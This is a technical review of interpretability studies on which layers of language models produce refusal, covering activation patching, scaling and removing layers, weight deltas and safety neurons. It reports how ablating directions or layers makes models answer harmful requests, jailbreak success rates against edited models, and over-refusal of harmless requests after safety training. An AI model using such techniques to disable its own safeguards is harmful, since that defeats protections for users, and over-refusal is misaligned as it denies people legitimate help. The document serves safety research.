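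*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) reports the only experiment here that covers every layer. Qwen3.5-VL-27B, which has 64 layers, refused 29.6% of 108 harmful claims when the user phrased them as statements and 8.3% when the user phrased them as questions. It refused 19.4% when "Yes" followed the question, so that the text again endorsed the claim.

To find where the phrasing takes effect, they used activation patching, which copies vectors from one run of the model into another at a chosen layer. They first tested layers 51 to 55 on seven claims that the model refused as statements but not as questions. Copying the question's vectors into the statement's run at all 22 positions, from the punctuation mark to the end of the prompt, removed the refusal in all seven cases at every layer tested. Copying only the last position removed it in four cases, or five at layer 55. They chose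 layer 52 by a secondary criterion, and patching there also removed the refusal in seven new cases.

However, copying all 22 positions cannot distinguish one layer from another. If the two prompts differ only in the punctuation mark, as in the example "They're stealing our jobs", the copied vectors contain everything that the mark has changed. The rest of the network then computes the same first token as it would for the question, whichever layer receives the copy. The intervention therefore works at layer 52, but this test does not show that it works better there than at other layers. Xu and colleagues note that other layers may be equally effective.

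They later ran a more informative sweep over all 64 layers, this time copying only the last two positions from the run with the statement into the run with the question and "Yes". They measured how much of the difference in the model's scores for the first reply token disappeared. The figures are medians over 13 cases, with layers counted from 1.

| Layer | Relative depth | Share of the difference removed |
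|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | 2–38% | at most 0.03 |
| 33 | 52% | 0.13 |
| 37 | 58% | 0.40 |
| 45 | 70% | 0.47 |
| 48 | 75% | 0.60 |
| 50 | 78% | 0.80 |
| 51–60 | 80–94% | 0.87–0.89 |
| 64 | 100% | 1.00 |

Fourteen further cases gave similar figures. The share must reach 1 at the last layer, because the vector there determines the first token. At layer 24, the last two positions contain little of what distinguishes the two prompts, and attention in later layers can still fetch the rest from the request's positions, which the researchers left unchanged. The sweep therefore shows the layer by which the relevant information has reached the end of the prompt, and earlier positions may have it well before that layer.

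In this model, too, refusal can be read at an earlier layer than this intervention can switch it. A difference-in-means direction predicted refusal with an AUC above 0.95 from layer 31 onwards, while copying the last two positions at layer 33 removed only 13% of the difference. Xu and colleagues could also tell the three phrasings apart at layer 1, and conclude that separation alone cannot explain refusal.

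### Size, type of refusal or method?

The later results look like this side by side. Some of the layer numbers may be off by one.

| Model | Study | Measurement | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | García-Ferrero and colleagues | Peak correlation with political refusal | 42 of 48 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-27B | Xu and colleagues | Start of the plateau when copying the last two positions | 51 of 64 | 80% |
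| Llama-3.1-8B | Miao and colleagues | Best classifier of refusal | 22 of 32 | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | Miao and colleagues | Best classifier of refusal | 25 of 36 | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Khindkar and Povarova | Largest effect of switching off harm features, three layers tested | 20 of 42 | 48% |

Model size explains the late peaks poorly, even though the two largest models have the latest ones. Among the 13 models of Arditi and colleagues, the reported layer is at an average depth of 49% in the four with at least 34 billion parameters and 54% in the nine smaller ones. The two earliest layers relative to total depth are in 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B have the same number of layers and nearly the same size, yet the layers reported for them are ten apart.

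The type of refusal may matter more. When García-Ferrero and colleagues suppressed political refusals in the 80-billion-parameter model, it still refused 99% of plainly harmful requests. In two 4-billion-parameter models, the same treatment reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 78% in one and from 99% to 55% in the other. The two kinds of refusal seem more distinct in the larger model, so layer 42 may be the best place to read political refusal rather than refusal in general.

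Settling this would require measuring several kinds of refusal in the same way at every layer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses this kind of design, splitting the direction at each layer into a part common to knowledge- and safety-based refusals and a part specific to each. The researchers intervene at the layer where their own curve peaks, so they don't treat the peak's statistical significance as independent confirmation. The same caution applies to any study that reports the best of several dozen layers.

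Most of the difference probably comes from how refusal was measured. Reading at the last position favours late layers, because information about the reply keeps arriving there. Adding a direction favours earlier layers, because later layers have to turn it into a refusal. When Khindkar and Povarova added a direction at layer 25, 28 or 31, the text broke down at lower strengths than at layer 20. The 80% rule of Arditi and colleagues also shifts their results towards earlier layers. So layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B may both be right, the first as a place where an added signal can still cause a refusal and the second as the place where refusal is easiest to predict.

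This explanation does not fit every case. Arditi and colleagues selected their direction for Qwen 72B by its effects, and it still came from 78% of the way through the layers. Reasoning models add a further complication because they write a chain of thought between the prompt and the answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), shifting the activations had less effect on refusal when the chain of thought was kept fixed than when the model could write a new one. In such models, some of what determines a refusal is in text that the model has not yet written when researchers read the activations at the last token of the prompt.

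## Which layers change refusal when they are scaled or removed?

Removing a direction from the residual stream doesn't change any weights, so it can't show which layers' weights produce a refusal. In 2024, two research groups tested whole layers and reached different answers about the same model, Llama-2-7b-chat. Li and colleagues strengthened ranges of layers and located the model's safety layers at 6 to 14. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) removed layers instead and identified layers 4 to 6. Later work gives some support for a broad region in the first half of the network, but not for the exact limits of either range. All the models in these experiments have 13 billion parameters or fewer.

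### Strengthening a range of layers

Li and colleagues multiply the weights of a range of layers by a constant α close to 1. An α above 1 strengthens what those layers add to the residual stream, and an α below 1 weakens it.

Scaling the weight matrices by α changes a layer's outputs by more than a factor of α, because the scaled matrices act one after another. In a Llama-type layer, the attention output passes through two of them, so it grows by a factor of about α². The MLP output depends on three, so it grows by roughly α³. With α = 1.15, the attention output grows by about 32% and the MLP output by about 52%. With α = 1.5, the attention output more than doubles and the MLP output more than triples. When the researchers applied α = 1.5 to layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and asked "How to kill time?", the model repeated a meaningless sentence about making a smile.

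Scaling layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2 reduced the number of harmful requests the model answered from 29 to 9, out of 520. Scaling layers 6 to 12 also gave 9, so this count can't be used to tell whether layer 6 belongs in the range. The unscaled model already refused nearly all the harmful requests, which left little room for improvement.

The researchers therefore switched to measuring over-refusal. They collected 721 harmless requests containing alarming verbs and counted how many the model refused. They reasoned that over-refusal is a by-product of safety training, so changing the same layers should affect it, and that it could vary far more than their previous measure.

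The search starts from the range where the angle gap between harmful and harmless requests opens and levels off. With the lower limit fixed, the researchers move the upper limit until the number of refusals peaks. They then fix the upper limit and move the lower one. These are the counts for Llama-2-7b-chat, with α = 1.15 and layers numbered from 0:

| Limit being moved | Layers scaled | Harmless requests refused |
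|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 169 |
| Upper | 9–12 | 187 |
| Upper | 9–13 | 227 |
| Upper | 9–14 | 237 |
| Upper | 9–15 | 218 |
| Upper | 9–16 | 219 |
| Lower | 8–14 | 263 |
| Lower | 7–14 | 268 |
| Lower | 6–14 | 297 |
| Lower | 5–14 | 189 |
| Lower | 4–14 | 202 |

The original model refuses 23% of the harmless requests. Strengthening layers 6 to 14 raises the share to 41%, the highest in the search, so these layers become the located band. Strengthening layer 5 as well lowers the share to 26%.

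Li and colleagues attribute such falls to dilution, in which strengthening a layer unrelated to safety reduces the relative weight of the layers that are related to it. This could explain the 19 refusals lost when layer 15 joins the range, but it explains the effect of layer 5 poorly. Adding layer 5 removes 108 of the 128 extra refusals, even though layers 6 to 14 keep the same scaled weights. An unrelated layer should not have such a large effect. More likely, later layers rely on something layer 5 supplies, and strengthening layer 5 disrupts them. If so, layer 5 matters for refusal even though it is outside the band.

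The same procedure gave these bands in the four models:

| Model | α | Located band | Share of the model's layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.2 | 6–12 | 22% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 1.15 | 6–14 | 28% |
| gemma-2b-it | 1.1 | 6–11 | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 0.8 | 11–15 | 16% |

Phi-3 provides the best evidence for the method because the researchers scaled its layers both down and up. The original model refused 270 of the harmless requests. Weakening layers 11 to 15 with α = 0.8 reduced this to 149, the lowest count among the nine ranges tested, and strengthening them with α = 1.2 raised it to 368, the highest. If scaling only disrupted the model, there would be no obvious reason for the same range to have the largest effect in both directions.

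### Over-refusal as a stand-in for safety

Over-refusal can increase without making a model safer. Strengthening a layer that makes alarming words more prominent could make the model refuse "How to kill a process" without helping it recognise a harmful request that uses mild words. The layers that affect over-refusal most would then differ from those that matter most for harmful requests.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scaling up a few layers increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Scaling layers 7 to 12 by 1.2 stopped the model from answering 20 of the 520 harmful requests, and scaling only layers 7 to 10 by the same factor raised refusals of harmless requests from 139 to 272. The intervention seems to make the model more likely to refuse any alarming request, harmful or not, and the method finds the layers where this tendency is easiest to increase.

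Li and colleagues' method of counting refusals adds some uncertainty. They generate only the first four to eight tokens of each reply, because their models signal a refusal at the start. This is quick, but it counts any reply that opens with a phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal, whatever the model would have written next.

### Can other researchers reproduce the bands?

Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers, which form 528 possible ranges of consecutive layers, and the search tested ten of them. It tried the lower limit of 6 only with an upper limit of 14. The count was also rising again, from 189 to 202, when the search stopped at layer 4. The procedure finds only a local peak, so a better range could exist.

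The result may also depend on α. The researchers change it in steps of 0.05 until the counts for different ranges have a standard deviation of about 15 to 20. At α = 1.05, the counts for Llama-2-7b-chat with upper limits from 13 to 16 lay between 183 and 187, and the highest was for layers 9 to 16, not 9 to 14. Such small differences are weak evidence about any layer. But choosing the factor that makes the counts vary most also makes a clear peak more likely, whether or not it would appear with other requests.

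In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) independently repeated the procedure on the same four models. They found the angle gap at similar layers with nine new sets of harmful requests, but could not reproduce the scaling results.

The original code for recognising refusals was not available, so the researchers counted refusals in two ways, by matching stock phrases and by asking GPT-4 Turbo to judge the replies. One of them also labelled 100 replies per model by hand. Agreement with these hand labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement), ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 0.70 to 0.93 for phrase matching.

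Neither way of counting reproduced the 169 refusals of the original Llama-2-7b-chat. No layers had been scaled in that model, so the two groups must have differed in how they ran it or what they counted as a refusal. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the sizes of the counts did not match. In Phi-3, the lowest count seemed to come when the range extended to the model's last layer, far beyond layer 15.

Li, Su and colleagues then replaced the harmless requests with two new sets from OR-Bench. The curves for Llama-2-7b-chat had several peaks, with upper limits at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 across the sets of requests. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the peaks were at layers 13, 16 and 28. The curve for gemma-2b-it was too smooth to give a precise limit even on the original requests, and Phi-3 had no clear minimum on the new requests.

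Some of these peaks may be side effects of strengthening many more layers. The range from layer 9 to layer 29 covers 21 of Llama-2's 32 layers, and strengthening that many could change replies for reasons unrelated to safety. The replication also kept the lower limit fixed, so it did not retest the sharp drop at layer 5. It doesn't rule out an important role for layers 6 to 14, but it shows that the upper limit depends on the requests and on the counting method, so there is little reason to treat layer 14 as a boundary.

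Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that freezing the bands protected against harmful training data no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

### Removing layers until refusal fails

Zhao, Li and colleagues proposed editing specific layers to defend against jailbreaks, a method they call layer-specific editing (LED). To find which layers to edit, they removed consecutive layers from the model. If layers 4 to 6 are removed, for example, layer 3's output vector goes straight into layer 7.

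The researchers first removed single layers, then longer ranges of up to about half the network, always keeping layer 0. If GPT-4 judged that the shortened model gave a harmful answer, each layer in the removed range received one point. They totalled the points over a set of harmful requests and called the highest-scoring layers the safety layers. These were layers 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B. Points were also concentrated in the early layers of Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-7B, and almost no late layers scored.

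The researchers chose the widths of these ranges, taking the top three layers in Llama-2-7B and the top five in Mistral-7B, so "4 to 6" does not mean that the effect ends at layer 6. The order of the search could also have influenced the scores. In the paper's description, the researchers stop removing layers once the answer is harmful, but the printed algorithm continues through every range. A search that began at layer 1 and stopped at the first success would favour early layers in any model.

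Their examples show that other layers can matter too. Llama-2-7B complied with a request for instructions on siphoning gas when the researchers removed layers 3 to 5, and also when they removed layers 7 to 11. These ranges do not overlap, and the second lies within Li and colleagues' band. Refusal of this request therefore seems to depend on more than one part of the network.

The second of these successes is doubtful, though. With layers 7 to 11 removed, the model generated instructions to find a gas station and fill up a gas tank. The judge counted this as a harmful answer, although it is useless as advice on siphoning.

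An important layer can also score low because removing it leaves the model unable to write a proper answer. For one offensive request, removing layers 3 to 5 produced a harmful answer, but removing layers 3 to 6 or 4 to 7 produced nonsense, which the judge counted as a failure even though the model had not gone back to refusing. Zhao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that some early layers are needed to understand the request.

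Mistral-7B often answers harmful requests even with all its layers in place, so the researchers put a safety instruction before the requests. Removing early layers may have stopped the model from following this instruction, rather than removing a refusal behaviour learned in training.

The researchers also edited individual layers of Mistral-7B by training them to produce refusals. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording a harmful request, succeeded 85.0% of the time against the original model. Editing layer 4 reduced this to 12.3%, editing layer 13 to 19.0%, and editing layer 26 only to 78.4%. This is good evidence that late layers are a poor place for such edits, but weak evidence that layers 2 to 6 are especially suitable, because editing layer 13 worked nearly as well.

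### Removal in newer models

Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), three members of the LED group, later repeated the removal test in *SoK* on Llama-2-7B and two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The intact models refused all 500 harmful requests. With suitable layers removed, they gave harmful answers to 92.8%, 91.4% and 92.6% of the requests respectively.

These rates are less impressive than they look, because a request counts as a success if removing any one range of layers produces a harmful answer. The original LED rule allows about 400 ranges in a 32-layer model. If each removal independently had a 1% chance of producing an answer judged harmful, about 98% of requests would count. The outcomes for overlapping ranges are related, so this calculation only shows how easily the rule can produce a high rate. The layers that appear in the successful ranges are more informative than the rates.

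In Llama-2-7B, layer 2 appeared most often, for about 76% of the requests. The share fell sharply from layer 3 to layer 5, then declined gradually to near zero beyond layer 13. The researchers concluded that the safety mechanism is concentrated in layers 2 to 12. They seem to count from 1, since their last layer is 32, so these are layers 1 to 11 in the numbering used above. The peak is therefore at layer 1, whereas it was previously at layers 4 to 6, even though the model and most of the method are the same.

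Another experiment gives less reason to single out the earliest layers. Zhao, Li and Sun used classifiers to find individual safety-related neurons in Llama-2-7B, then zeroed them in one group of seven layers at a time. They also shifted the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones, again one group at a time. The percentages are the shares of harmful requests that led to harmful answers.

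| Layers changed, as numbered in the study | Neurons set to zero | Activations shifted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.8% | 92.8% |
| 2–8 | 10.8% | 66.8% |
| 12–18 | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| 22–28 | 0.4% | 54.8% |

The neurons in late layers clearly mattered less than those in early and middle layers. But the effects of the early and middle groups differed by only 2.8 percentage points, and no single group came close to the effect of all the layers together. Shifting the activations worked at every depth, so it gives little evidence of where refusal is located.

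### Why the tests disagree about Llama-2

Both groups count layers from 0, so the ranges 6 to 14 and 4 to 6 share layer 6. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they call the two sets of layers entirely different. The overlap is only one layer, though, and other methods give additional ranges for the same model.

| Study | Test on Llama-2 7B chat | Layers, counted from 0 |
|---|---|---|
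| Li and colleagues | Strengthening, most refusals of harmless requests | 6–14 |
| Li, Su and colleagues | The same test with other requests, lower limit fixed at 9 | Upper limits at 16, 20, 24 and 29 |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | Removal, three highest-scoring layers | 4–6 |
| Zhao, Li and Sun | Removal, broad range of effective layers | 1–11 |

*From Concepts to Components* (2025), which looks for groups of attention heads linked to a concept, places most of this model's safety-related heads between the 11th and 18th layers. That range overlaps with the band reported by Li and colleagues but not with layers 4 to 6.

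The broad removal range includes six of the nine layers in Li and colleagues' band, so part of the disagreement comes from reporting only the top three layers. The rest probably arises because removal tests which layers the model needs to refuse a harmful request, while strengthening tests which layers can make it refuse a harmless one.

Scaling a layer can reveal that it affects refusal even when removing that layer alone does not. Suppose a model refuses when a signal exceeds 1, and layers 8 and 10 each add 1.2 to it for a harmful request. Removing either layer leaves 1.2, so the model still refuses. For a harmless but alarming request, each layer adds 0.45, for a total of 0.9, and the model answers. Increasing either layer's contribution by half raises the total to about 1.13, and the model refuses.

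Suppose that layer 2 helps the model represent what the words of the request mean. Removing it stops the refusal because layers 8 and 10 no longer receive the information they respond to. Strengthening it adds no refusals because the model already represents the meaning of the words, so only removal identifies layer 2.

Removal also favours early layers for a more general reason. Let c(k) be everything that layer k adds to the residual stream, and c′(k) what it adds once layer l is missing. The final vector then changes by:

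−c(l) + the sum of [c′(k) − c(k)] over all later layers k

The first term is the removed layer's missing contribution, and the sum is the disturbance in later layers, which now receive input unlike their training input. Removing layer 4 of a 32-layer model disturbs 27 later layers, while removing layer 28 disturbs only three. A large effect from removing an early layer may therefore come mostly from the disturbance to later layers. Scaling a layer also disturbs later layers, though less severely, which may be why strengthening layer 5 undoes most of the effect of strengthening layers 6 to 14.

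Neither scaling nor removing layers distinguishes weights that safety training changed from weights that pretraining had already set. In the invented ten-layer network, safety training changes only layer 5, but removing layer 3 or layer 8 stops the refusal as effectively as removing layer 5. Finding the layers that safety training changed requires a comparison with the base model.

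## Which layers' weights change most in safety training?

The safety delta shows which weights training changed, and its size in each layer is easy to calculate. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) plots these sizes for two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but it gives no figures for individual layers and doesn't say which layers changed most. In the paper's experiments, adding ordinary examples to the safety data changed the weights more but improved safety less, which suggests that the size of the change is a poor guide to behaviour.

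### Measuring a weight change

The usual measure is the Frobenius norm, which treats the matrix as one long list of numbers and takes its length:

‖ΔW‖ = √(sum of the squares of all entries of ΔW)

For a whole layer, one can add the squared norms of its matrices and take the square root of the total.

The raw norm of the weight change, ‖ΔW‖, can mislead when the matrices differ in size. In Mistral-7B, each MLP matrix has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, 3.5 times as many as a 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrix. If training changed every entry by the same amount, the norm of the change would be 1.87 times as large for the MLP matrix. Dividing by the norm of the original weights gives a relative change, ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, which largely removes this effect. It also accounts for the scale of the weights, since a change of 0.01 is proportionally larger for a weight of 0.02 than for a weight of 1.

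Neither norm shows whether the change is concentrated in a few directions. For that, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along the direction v, multiplies that amount by the singular value σ, and writes the result along the direction u. The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so the share of the change carried by the k largest is:

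share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

If a weight change has singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the largest accounts for 9/12, or 75%, of its squared norm. Four equal singular values of about 1.73 give the same norm, but each accounts for only 25% of its square.

### What the measurements show

Mou and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests, so their weight deltas reflect only the additional training. They compared refusal training, which uses harmful requests paired with safe answers, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. They trained on about 4,000 jailbreak examples, either alone or mixed with 12,000 ordinary ones. They also compared full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original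 weights fixed and learns a delta with only a few non-zero singular values.

DPO changed the weights much less than refusal training did, and LoRA changed them more than full training did in most layers. The training settings may explain both results. Refusal training went through its data three times and DPO once, while LoRA used a learning rate ten times that of full training.

The effects on behaviour did not correspond to the size of the weight change. The table shows the results of refusal training for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The middle column is the share of unsafe replies on a set of jailbreak prompts, and the last is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

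| Training | Unsafe replies | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.30% | 54.48% |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.34% |
| All weights, safety and ordinary data | 15.30% | 63.41% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.49% |

Full training on safety data alone changed the weights less than training on the mixture, yet it almost eliminated unsafe replies and cut the exam score to 9.34%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model often gave no valid answer. The researchers found that models trained this way frequently refused harmless requests, which probably explains the missing answers.

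LoRA kept the exam score almost intact despite its larger weight changes. Compared with full training, it also shifted activations less for harmless requests and more for jailbreaks.

Mou and colleagues found that, for LoRA ranks from 4 to 20, the weight change has as many non-negligible singular values as the chosen rank. LoRA builds this change from two narrow matrices, so it cannot have more. The low rank therefore comes from the method and does not show that safety needs only a few directions.

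*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses each layer's delta differently, to constrain LoRA fine-tuning of an aligned model. It is meant to keep only the part of the new update that agrees with the chat model's safety delta, V. The method multiplies the update by VVᵀ/‖V‖, but only in layers where this would change the update's direction substantially.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning it to summarise dialogues, with 100 harmful examples mixed into the data. Modifying seven of the LoRA updates cut the share of harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase from 45.45% to 8.79%, while the summary score fell only from 50.66% to 49.79%. They describe the seven updates as about 11% of the layers, which fits seven out of the 64 attention matrices they trained, two in each of the 32 layers.

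These seven updates agreed least with the delta, but the delta was not necessarily largest there. The method may also work partly by shrinking the updates, because a smaller V makes the modified update smaller too. When Hsu and colleagues trained the model on harmful examples only and then modified every update, it answered 3.03% of harmful requests, the same as before the training. Its general quality score was 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31 originally. Erasing most of the new training would have produced the same result.

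### Why a large change can have little effect

Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates. The first is the refusal direction and the second is something else, such as chatty tone. A harmful request enters layer A as the vector (0, 1), then passes to the next layer, B. To keep the arithmetic simple, the original weights of both layers add nothing, so each layer adds only ΔW times the vector it receives.

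- Layer A: ΔW has rows (0, 0) and (0, 5), so its norm is 5.
- Layer B: ΔW has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), so its norm is 1.

| Changes applied | Final vector | Amount along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Layer A only | (0, 6) | 0 |
| Layer B only | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Both | (6, 6) | 6 |

Layer A's change is five times as large as layer B's, but on its own it adds nothing to refusal because its output is perpendicular to the refusal direction. Layer B's change points along that direction and does affect refusal. With both changes in place, layer B responds to what layer A has added, and the refusal signal rises to 6. A perpendicular change can therefore affect refusal if a later layer converts it into the refusal direction.

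The effect also depends on the input. For an input vector x, the size of what the delta adds is given by:

‖ΔWx‖² = σ₁²(v₁ · x)² + σ₂²(v₂ · x)² + …

Even a delta with a large norm does nothing to a request whose vector is perpendicular to all of the v directions.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) found this kind of selectivity in a small transformer trained on an artificial language. Each input combined tokens for a task with tokens for its object, and only some combinations counted as unsafe, just as "design" is harmless before "cycle" but not before "bomb". Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe combinations with a special null token. The researchers subtracted the instruction-trained model's weights from the safety-trained model's, so ordinary instruction training could not account for the difference.

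In the sixth and last layer, the delta's 15 strongest directions had an effect close to zero for safe inputs and a much larger one for unsafe inputs. For jailbreaks that succeeded, the effect was about as small as for safe inputs, which would explain why the model answered those jailbreaks. The delta also changed the output mostly along directions that the original matrix hardly used. This was much less true of the delta from ordinary instruction training.

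Jain and colleagues then multiplied the delta by a factor α before adding it to the instruction-trained weights. With α above 1, the model that had learned only from example answers became more robust to jailbreaks and still performed well on safe inputs. This is better evidence than a norm because it shows how the change affects the model's behaviour. But it provides little evidence about which layers matter, since the researchers concentrated on one MLP matrix in each of the last two layers. They chose these layers because safe and unsafe inputs formed the most distinct groups there, not because the weights had changed most.

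Neurons can contribute to a change in behaviour even when their weights hardly change. Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO reduces toxic text in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. According to Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, that work suggests that DPO left the weights of many toxicity-related neurons largely unchanged and mainly suppressed their activations. A map of weight changes would miss these neurons, even though their reduced activity changed the model's behaviour.

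### Safety neurons by depth

Chen, Wang and colleagues looked for the neurons whose activations change most in safety training. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values inside an MLP, and Llama-2-7B has 11,008 of them in each layer. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B first on ordinary conversations and then, using DPO, on preferences for harmless answers. They used (IA)³ in both stages, which learns a scaling factor for each neuron and leaves the underlying weights unchanged.

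Each neuron's change score is the root mean square of the difference between its activations on the same text before and after DPO. The safety neurons are the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores, 3% to 6% of each model's total.

| Model | Where the safety neurons are |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Many layers, but mostly deep ones |
| Mistral-7B | Many layers, but mostly deep ones |
| Gemma-7B | Mainly the first and last layers |

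In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the lower-scoring neurons in this group lie closer to the middle layers. In Gemma-7B, the neurons that changed most are in the early layers. Chen, Wang and colleagues think the likely cause is Gemma's architecture, which has 28 layers instead of 32, each with 24,576 neurons, and uses a different activation function.

The neurons do affect safety. The researchers copied their activations from the DPO model into the earlier model at every step as it wrote its answer. A separate model then scored the answers for harmfulness, with lower scores being safer. In Llama-2-7B, the score fell from −2.4 to −12.0, about the same as the DPO model's −11.8. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons, with the same number from each layer, had no effect. The improvement therefore depended on which neurons were copied within each layer, not just on which layers they came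 from.

The deep-layer peak is weak evidence that safety training acts mainly on deep layers, because activations there also reflect changes made in earlier layers. The scores also measure absolute differences, which favours layers where activations are generally large. Most of the top neurons the researchers list for Llama-2-7B are in layers 26 to 30, and these neurons promote tokens with no obvious connection to safety, such as conjunctions, closing brackets and words for food.

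### Instruction training and chat formatting

Subtracting a base model's weights from a chat model's gives a delta that reflects both instruction training and safety training. This applies to the Llama pair of Zong and colleagues, the Llama comparisons of Jain and colleagues, and the delta of Hsu and colleagues, who acknowledge it. A layer with a large norm in such a delta may have changed because the model was learning to hold a conversation rather than to behave safely.

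Activations have a further complication, because researchers usually give the chat model its template and the base model plain text. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, separates the effect of the template from that of training. The method records residual stream vectors at the last token of 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, in both models, with and without the chat template. For a request x, it compares four differences:

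- naive: aligned model(x with template) − base model(x as plain text)
- template-controlled: aligned model(x with template) − base model(x with template)
- within-aligned: aligned model(x with template) − aligned model(x as plain text)
- difference-in-differences: the template-controlled difference for a harmful request − the average template-controlled difference over harmless requests

The naive difference mixes the effects of training and formatting. The template-controlled version gives both models the same text, and the within-aligned version measures the effect of the template alone on the aligned model. The difference-in-differences also removes the effect of training on how the model processes harmless requests, leaving only the effect specific to harmful ones.

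For each version, Nakamura collected the differences for all harmful requests into a matrix and counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variation. The table gives this count, averaged over the layers. The figures are approximate because they come from rounded ratios.

| Model | Naive | Template-controlled | Within-aligned | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 | 54 | 41 |
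| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 17 | 60 | 43 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 | 16 | 40 | 59 |

Using the same template for both models reduces the number of directions by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. The number of directions does not measure the size of the shift, so this reduction does not mean that formatting caused half or three quarters of the change.

The low counts also reflect more than the safety change, because most of the template-controlled shift lies along one average direction that harmful and harmless requests share. When Nakamura subtracted the average shift, the count rose to between 76 and 80.

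A two-coordinate example shows why the last subtraction matters. Suppose training shifts harmful requests by (10, 3) and harmless ones by (10, 0), where the first coordinate is general chat style and the second is refusal. The shift for harmful requests is mostly chat style, so its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only 0.29. Subtracting the harmless shift leaves (0, 3), which is purely refusal.

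The cosine similarity between the strongest direction and the refusal direction defined by Arditi and colleagues was between 0.18 and 0.39 for both the naive and the template-controlled versions. It was higher for the difference-in-differences version, at 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen.

Some of this agreement follows from the definitions. The refusal direction used here is the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the aligned model. The average difference-in-differences is that direction minus the same difference in the base model, so the two must be similar unless the base model already separates the requests strongly. The lower figure for Qwen may mean that more of the separation existed before alignment.

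The template-controlled count has no consistent trend with depth in the few layers for which Nakamura lists it separately. In Qwen, it rises from 5 at layer 13 to 19 at layer 18 and 49 at layer 24. In Llama, it falls from 19 at layer 14 to 13 at layer 18.

Removing directions from the aligned model's activations again shows that a large component of the shift can have little effect on refusal. Nakamura removed the three strongest template-controlled directions from layers between 45% and 70% of the way through each model. Refusals of 100 harmful requests fell from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama, while removing three random directions changed little. In Llama, removing only the strongest direction reduced refusals to 84%, but removing only the second strongest, which is the second-largest component of the shift, left them at 99%.

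The protocol corrects activation measurements but cannot remove instruction training from a weight delta. Weight deltas need a different control, such as training the same starting model on safety data and on unrelated data, then comparing the deltas layer by layer. Mou and colleagues did part of this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 4,000 finance examples and, separately, on 4,000 programming examples. Of the three deltas, the safety delta overlapped least with the main directions of the original weights and damaged general performance least. They don't report how the deltas compare in size in each layer.

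## Which layers' weights give refusal to a model that lacks it?

Copying changed weights into the base model tests whether they make it refuse, which the size of the changes can't show. Zong and colleagues did this in most detail, on two pairs of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Copying all the MLP weights of RealSafe-R1-7B made its base model refuse 61 of 100 harmful requests, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. No block of four MLP layers produced more than 13 refusals. Most of the effect therefore needs many layers at once, though layers 8 to 11 probably have a small advantage over other blocks. This is a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network.

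### What copying weights can show

The hybrid model uses the aligned model's weights for the chosen matrices and the base model's weights everywhere else:

W = W(base) + ΔW for the copied matrices

W = W(base) for all the others

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, give a general measure of the result:

share restored = (score of hybrid − score of base) / (score of aligned model − score of base)

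They study instruction following, not refusal, and their score is the similarity between an activation and an instruction direction. When researchers copy only one component's weights into the base model, the earlier layers stay unchanged, so any effect comes from the change in that component and not from changed signals it passes on.

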